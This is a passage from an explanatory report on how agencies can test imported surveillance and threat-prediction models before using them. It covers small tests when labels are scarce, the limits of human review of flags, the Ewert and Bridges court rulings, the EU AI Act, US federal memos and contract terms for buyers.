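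What a buyer hears from references also depends on which customers it calls. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. A hospital that spoke only to the site with 0.83 would have heard an accurate account, but the model might still have been useless in its own wards.

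Finally, a seller may count "hits" among people who were already under suspicion, as SKYNET's analysts did. Suppose a model flags 100 people, 20 of whom were already on a watchlist. Those 20 show only that the model and the watchlist overlap. If 2 of the other 80 are members, the precision among new suspects is 2.5 percent, which is the figure that matters to an agency looking for people it doesn't know about.

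### When there are too few trustworthy labels

Some agencies can't run the full protocol. The group may have only a handful of known members in the country, or the law may forbid investigating thousands of people who aren't suspects. These agencies can still run two smaller tests, either of which can give them a reason to reject the model.

One test requires only the share of people the model flags and an upper limit on the target group's share of the population. Only flags on members of the group are correct, so precision can't be higher than the group's share of the population divided by the share of people flagged. If the model flags 60 of 3,000 randomly chosen subscribers, or 2 percent, and the group makes up at most 0.1 percent of the population, precision is at most 5 percent. Allowing for sampling error raises that limit to about 6 percent. The buyer can calculate this without investigating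 anyone. But a low share of flags doesn't show that the model works, because the few people it flags could all be outside the group.

The other test uses volunteers, such as journalists, traders, aid workers and long-distance drivers, who are known to be innocent but have habits similar to those of members. If the model flags 30 of 300 such volunteers, its false-alarm rate among people like them is probably between 7 and 14 percent. If it flags none, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent. This test doesn't measure how many members the model detects.

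If the model passes both tests, the buyer still won't know its detection rate or precision. The case for using it anyway is that agencies already act on untested tips and hunches, and refusing every tool that lacks a full validation could leave them with methods that are no better. Even a moderately informative model could help analysts decide which files to read first, though they would still need other evidence before acting against anyone.

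The first reason to decline is that a lead is hard to weigh when its accuracy is unknown. Suppose other evidence gives a man a 10 percent chance of belonging to the group, and the model then flags him. If a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 90, as the SIM-card rule did in its source country, his chance rises to 91 percent. If the rule is uninformative in the target country, his chance stays at 10 percent. An analyst who wrongly assumes the rule works as well as it did in the source country will treat a 10 percent chance as a 91 percent chance. Even when the model is only one lead among several, the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give it.

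An officer's mistaken belief about people who change SIM cards affects only the cases that officer handles, but a model applies the same mistake to every subscriber in the country at once. Restricted uses also tend to expand. Abraham's sources said that Lavender's operators kept changing the score at which someone became a suspect.

On balance, an agency should decline an unvalidated model if a flag could lead to a search, an arrest, a deportation or an attack. Limited use is defensible only if a false alarm would do the person almost no harm and the use produces evidence about how well the model works. For example, an agency could take files it had already opened for other reasons and randomly assign half to be read in order of the model's scores and half in the usual order. It would then compare how many of the first cases read in each half were later confirmed by independent evidence.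 The agency would not open a file because of a score or treat a score as evidence. If the two halves do equally well by a date set in advance, the agency should stop using the model.

### Can human review make up for weak validation?

Having a person check every flag, which sellers and agencies often offer as an answer to doubts about a model, can help, but how much depends on how well the reviewers tell members from innocent people. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the members among the flagged people and 20 percent of the others. Their approval then multiplies the odds of membership by 4.5. If the model's precision was 43 percent, 77 percent of the confirmed flags are correct, but if it was 2 percent, only about 8 percent are. Reviewers also can't find the members whom the model missed.

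Weak models also give reviewers more work. If an agency screened a million subscribers with a model that had the failed SIM-card rule's error rates, it would have to review about 30,700 flagged people. At two hours each, the reviews would occupy about 30 analysts for a year. An agency with five analysts would have to shorten each review, even though there would be more errors to catch.

Reviewers need information that the model didn't use. A reviewer who checks a border stamp or interviews an employer can discover that a frequent traveler is a truck driver, but one who only looks at the same phone records on a map may find the travel suspicious for the same reason the model did. Seeing the score can make this worse, as it may have done for the Dutch probation staff who used OxRec. If reviewers confirm the flags on 95 percent of members and 80 percent of innocent people, their review raises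 precision from 2 percent to only 2.4 percent.

ShotSpotter also relies on human reviewers. According to an Associated Press report carried by NCJA, the company instructs them in a confidential document to listen to each recording and consider, among other things, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". One person quoted in the report said of ambiguous sounds that "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot." The company calls the reviewers a positive check on the algorithm. They may well remove many false alarms, but to find out how many, a buyer would have to play them recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks.

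An agency can test its own reviewers in a similar way, even if it has no reliable labels. It can mix 100 flagged files with 100 files from randomly chosen people who were not flagged, remove the scores and ask the reviewers which people look like members. If they pick 40 of the flagged people and 35 of the others, their approval of a flag means very little. If they pick 40 of the flagged people and only 2 of the others, they can tell the two sets of files apart, although they may be responding to the same travel patterns as the model. The agency would still need to know who the members are to learn whether the reviewers are right. The test intrudes on 100 people whom nobody suspects, so the agency should ask for volunteers or use files it already holds lawfully.

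*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a silent trial of a model before studying how doctors respond to it. Threat models need the same order of testing. If an agency tests a model only with officers seeing its scores, a good result could come from officers correcting a useless model, and it may disappear when they get busier or begin to trust the scores.

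## What can contracts and laws oblige a seller to show?

A buyer can't run a silent trial if the seller won't supply a fixed version of the model, and can't audit labels that the seller keeps secret. Few laws force a seller to cooperate. In two leading cases about untested tools, one in Canada and one in Britain, the claimants sued the public bodies that used the tools rather than the companies or researchers that supplied them.

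### Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, is serving two life sentences. In April 2000 he began complaining that the federal prison service was assessing him with tools built and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The case eventually covered five tools, including the PCL-R and the VRAG. Their scores influenced his security classification, his requests for escorted absences and the service's advice on parole. The service told him it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an independent opinion, but it never did.

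In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that the service had broken a law requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders was as accurate as possible. The government argued that this meant only keeping accurate records, and the two dissenting judges agreed. The majority held that a risk score is also information about a person. It added that the government valued these tools because science could validate them, and that this was a further reason to require validation.

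The main dispute was over what Ewert had to prove. His expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, said that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he couldn't say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal had rejected the claim because nobody had shown that the tools produced false results, or were likely to. The Supreme Court asked instead whether the service had taken reasonable steps to find out. The service had known of the concerns since at least 2000 and had done no research on these five tools, although it had studied other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

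This difference would matter a great deal to someone flagged by an imported threat model. They have no access to the data needed to prove the model wrong, but they may be able to show that the agency never checked it.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed because of the same lack of evidence. To show that the tools were arbitrary, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's testimony did not establish that. All nine judges rejected these claims, and the court did not find that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

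The remedy was also limited. To keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, then change how it used them or stop using them if the results required it. The court set no deadline or method for the research. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary of *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018) explains that Ewert would still have to bring a separate case to challenge any decision about him.

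Since the trial, researchers have tested some of the tools on Indigenous offenders, including the PCL-R (Olver and colleagues, 2018) and the Static-99R, a scale for sexual reoffending (Lee, Hanson and Blais, 2020). In both studies, the scores ranked Indigenous offenders by risk better than chance. This answers only part of the court's question, because a scale can rank people fairly well and still overstate everyone's risk. In 2022, Canada's auditor general reported that the service was placing Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other men. The service bases those placements partly on another scale, which wasn't among Ewert's five. The disparity doesn't prove that this scale is wrong, but it is the kind of outcome that worried the court.

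### Bridges and the supplier's secret training data

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges twice with live face recognition during a pilot project in Cardiff, the second time at a protest in March 2018. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled the deployments unlawful. *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* (Tomlinson, 2020) calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The court found that the rules gave the police too much discretion, that their data protection assessment was inadequate, and that they had not complied with the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate.

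The equality ground is the most relevant to exports. The software's supplier, NEC, refused to describe its training data because the information was commercially confidential. Bridges's expert said he couldn't assess the software for bias without that information. The court accepted that NEC might have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police couldn't pass their legal duty on to a supplier. The police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through an independent test, that the software had no unacceptable racial or gender bias. Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, which supported the case, writes in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that a public body can't meet the duty by pointing to a lack of evidence.

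The police pointed out that an officer had reviewed the alerts and found no sign of bias. But the system deleted the data of everyone who triggered no alert, so nobody could calculate a false-alarm rate for any group. The police also relied on officers to check each match before acting. The court replied that people also make identification mistakes, and that such a check doesn't replace an inquiry into whether the software discriminates.

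The court neither found that the software was biased nor ordered NEC to disclose anything. The National Physical Laboratory later measured the NEC algorithm's errors on volunteers, which didn't require NEC's training photos. A supplier's refusal to reveal its training data therefore doesn't justify skipping a local test.

Judgments like these put indirect pressure on sellers, because a police force that may lose in court has a reason to demand evidence before it buys. That pressure depends on people finding out that a system has scored them, and a phone subscriber can't see a score the way Bridges could see the police van.

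### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the "provider", usually the company that develops or sells a system. Its requirements apply mainly to uses it classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring, many kinds of biometric identification and police assessments of whether someone will offend.

Article 10(4) comes closest to a rule about exported models. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. A seller of the SIM-card rule would have to consider, for example, whether families in the buyer's country share handsets. Article 10(3) also requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the buyer will use the system.

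Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, authorities must presume that a system complies with Article 10(4), the first of these rules, if its provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting of use. This presumption doesn't cover Article 10(3) or the Act's separate requirements on accuracy.

Neither article sets a maximum error rate. Local data can also contain local mistakes. In the earlier example of police who investigated half of all frequent card changers, the arrest records came from the right country, but a model trained on them would still have reproduced the officers' false belief. The duty also depends on the product's "intended purpose", which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A buyer should insist on a description that names the country, the people and the decision the model will support.

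Providers must also give buyers instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives further rights to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the new provider, and the original one must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A police force that buys a finished high-risk product and uses it as intended doesn't become a provider, so it has to negotiate access for testing itself.

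The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, most of which would have applied from August 2, 2026:

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as policing, border control and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

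The last row leaves a gap for exported models, because a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterward without meeting the new requirements. For example, it could sell a credit model to a lender in one EU country in 2027 and sell the same model to lenders in other EU countries for years.

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. The text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives one justification, which is that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the Act applies if an intelligence service shares a threat model with police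 who use it to investigate burglaries. But the line between national and public security is hard to draw, and the exclusion may conflict with earlier rulings of the EU's courts, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars.

The Act generally doesn't cover systems that European companies sell only outside the EU. It defines "placing on the market" as supplying a system on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for use in the EU. Foreign providers and users are covered if the system's output is used in the EU, but a French company that sells a finished model to a police force in West Africa has no duties under these definitions if the police use the results only at home. The Act's bans have the same limit. One prohibits companies from selling software in the EU that uses profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but it doesn't stop them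 from exporting that software.

A hosted service is a less clear case. If the French company ran the model in Paris and sent flags abroad, someone could argue that the company was using an AI system within the EU. That argument would be risky for a buyer to rely on, because a court might decide that the foreign police force was the user.

### US federal rules

American rules come closer to requiring testing AI in the conditions where it will be used, but they apply to federal agencies, not exporters. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They define AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. Law enforcement tools that assess the risk an individual poses are presumed to be high-impact.

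Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and assess its likely effects. Afterward it must monitor the system, keep trained people in charge and offer those affected a way to appeal. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency has to test from outside, either by submitting queries and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data to run. The second method requires caution because the vendor can see the test cases. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular use, for example if meeting them would seriously impede critical operations.

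The purchasing memo turns some of this into contract terms. Agencies must make sure they can monitor and evaluate a high-impact system after they buy it, and must require vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. These memos are more useful to a foreign buyer as a model for its own contracts than as protection, since an American company doesn't have to offer foreign governments the same terms.

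Both memos exclude national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence work, military command and weapons. SKYNET would probably have fallen within that exclusion. The memos also wouldn't cover the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, because an officer who adds up points on paper isn't using AI. A rule that applied to any scoring method, with or without software, would cover the guide.

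The Biden administration had issued a separate framework for national security AI in October 2024. It listed classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist as a high-impact use and called for testing in realistic conditions, but it too allowed waivers. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of policies stemming from Biden's main order on AI.

### Legal reviews of weapons

An army that uses a classifier to choose targets may have to review it under the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that develops or acquires one must determine whether using it would violate international law in some or all circumstances, so an importing army can't simply accept the exporting country's conclusion.

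A weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I could examine how a system performs in the population where it will be used. An army can't judge whether a system distinguishes fighters from civilians without knowing its false-alarm rate among the civilians it will score. However, Article 36 prescribes no tests and doesn't require a state to publish its findings. Few states are known to carry out such reviews systematically. The United States and Israel haven't ratified the protocol, although the US military reviews new weapons under its own policies.

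Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. An army that calls its classifier an intelligence database, as the Israeli military describes the system behind the Lavender reports, may conclude that no review is necessary. Article 36 has even less bearing on police who use a similar model to make arrests in peacetime.

### Export controls and export promotion

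Governments that license exports of surveillance technology could ask for test results from the destination country, but the main EU and US rules don't require them. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers technology with both civilian and military uses. It lets authorities demand a license for cyber-surveillance products that aren't on its control list if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. US officials also consider human rights when they decide on certain licenses.

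These controls address what the buyer intends to do, not how often the product is wrong. Authorities might refuse a license for an accurate model going to a government that jails its critics, but grant one for an inaccurate model going to a government with a good reputation. The second model could lead police to arrest innocent people. Authorities could reduce that risk by requiring exporters to include in each application the results of a local test, or a statement that none exists.

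Governments could also ask for evidence when companies seek support for their exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a program that supports exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The order requires companies seeking this support to name their target countries, describe their business model, protect their systems against cyberattacks and comply with export controls. It doesn't require them to show that an application works on people in the destination country.

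### What to put in the contract

With so little help from the law, a buyer has to secure most of its evidence by contract. Its bargaining power is greatest before it signs, and these are the terms it needs:

| Term | What the seller must do |
|---|---|
| Access for testing | Supply the exact version it will deploy, and allow enough queries to test it |
| Source population and labels | State whose data it used, from where and when, who assigned the labels and by what definition, and what share of training examples had the trait |
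| Local acceptance test | Accept error limits, set in advance, that an independent tester will check on local people |
| Notice of changes | Announce every change to the model, threshold or data processing, and keep the old version running until the buyer has tested the new one |
| Logs | Record each score with its date, input data, model version and threshold |
| Right to publish | Allow the buyer and tester to release error rates, including unfavorable ones |
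| Refund and withdrawal | Return the money and help shut the system down if it misses the limits, at acceptance or in a later test |

The buyer can't correct for base rates without knowing what share of the training examples had the trait. If the seller doesn't know who assigned the labels, the seller should disclose that in the contract, and the buyer should treat the advertised accuracy as unproven.

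The acceptance test should measure detection and false-alarm rates, using the sample sizes and uncertainty limits described in the previous section. Precision is a poor basis for a payment clause because it depends on the local base rate, which the seller can't control. The buyer should work out in advance which error rates would give it the precision it needs.

Payment terms can show how confident a seller is. Suppose a model sells for $10 million, and the seller spends $4 million to install it and support the test. If the buyer pays everything on delivery, any seller makes $6 million, whether or not the model works. If the buyer instead pays $3 million on delivery and $7 million only if the model passes, the seller's profit depends on the chance of passing. A seller that privately expects an 80 percent chance would receive $8.6 million on average, for a profit of $4.6 million. One that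 expects a 10 percent chance would receive $3.7 million on average and lose $300,000, so it has a reason not to bid.

A seller might fear that the buyer will fail a good model to avoid paying. The seller can reasonably ask for a tester that neither side controls and whose fee doesn't depend on the result.

Logs matter most after something goes wrong. When the Dutch inspectorate examined OxRec, it could compare the intended formula with the one in use. A buyer of a hosted service, however, may not know which version produced a score last year. With complete logs, the buyer can find everyone a faulty version flagged and review their cases. The contract should require the seller to help with that review, because refunding the buyer doesn't help people who were detained. The logs are sensitive records about innocent people, so the buyer needs to restrict access to them and set a date for deleting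 them.

A contract needs to state explicitly that the buyer may publish test results, because software licenses sometimes forbid customers to publish performance tests. A buyer bound by such a term can't use its results to warn other countries considering the same classifier. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering database comparison in the early 1980s reportedly led Oracle to adopt one.

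### Sellers' objections

Sellers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a fair argument against handing a competitor the model's weights or code, but a buyer can measure error rates without them. A third party with a security clearance can run the test in these steps:

1. The seller gives the tester a sealed copy of the model and records its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.
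2. The agency gives the tester local records and the true status of each person, which the seller never sees.
3. The tester runs the model and reports only the error rates, sample sizes and uncertainty to both sides.
4. The agency checks the hash again when it installs the model, to confirm that it received the version that passed.

The last step doesn't work for a hosted service, because the buyer never holds the file. The buyer can instead resubmit some of the same test cases periodically, mixed with ordinary queries so the seller can't recognize them, and check whether the scores have changed.

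Sellers have a weaker case for keeping the definition of the labels secret. A competitor would learn little from a definition such as "people convicted of membership between 2015 and 2020", and without it the buyer can't tell what the model predicts.

The security objection is that members of an armed group could use published details to avoid detection. The Kenyan experiment supports this concern, but its participants learned which behaviors counted. Someone who reads that a model falsely flags 3 percent of people in border districts doesn't learn which habit to change. The agency can publish error rates while keeping the features, the threshold and the identities of test subjects secret. If even the error rates are too sensitive to publish, a court or parliamentary committee with the necessary clearance should receive them, so that the agency can't hold back unfavorable findings as Australia's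 government did with VERA-2R.

Cost is a more serious objection. In the previous section's example, an agency had to check 4,050 non-members to guarantee a precision of 50 percent. If two investigators each spend two hours on every person, that takes 16,200 hours, or about eight investigators working for a year. Paying for this could make a small contract unprofitable for the seller. But the check takes only about a quarter of the work needed to review the failed SIM-card rule's flags for a year. The buyer gains most from the test, so it should normally budget for it, and the seller should pay for any retest after a failure.

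Some sellers will say they can't promise results in a country where they have no data. That is honest, but it also means they can't advertise the model as accurate there. The two sides could agree on a paid silent trial with no obligation to buy.

Without trustworthy labels, even a third-party tester can't measure a detection rate, but the contract can require the seller to admit that no measured rate exists.

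Even a good contract depends on a buyer that wants to enforce it. An agency that mainly wants a justification for arrests may never demand its refund, and the people it arrests usually can't sue under a contract they didn't sign. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, and their courts and legislatures often have the least power over security agencies. Ewert and Bridges won because statutes imposed duties on the prison service and the police, regardless of what they had agreed with their suppliers. In a country without such laws, published test results may be the only evidence that someone wrongly flagged by a model has.
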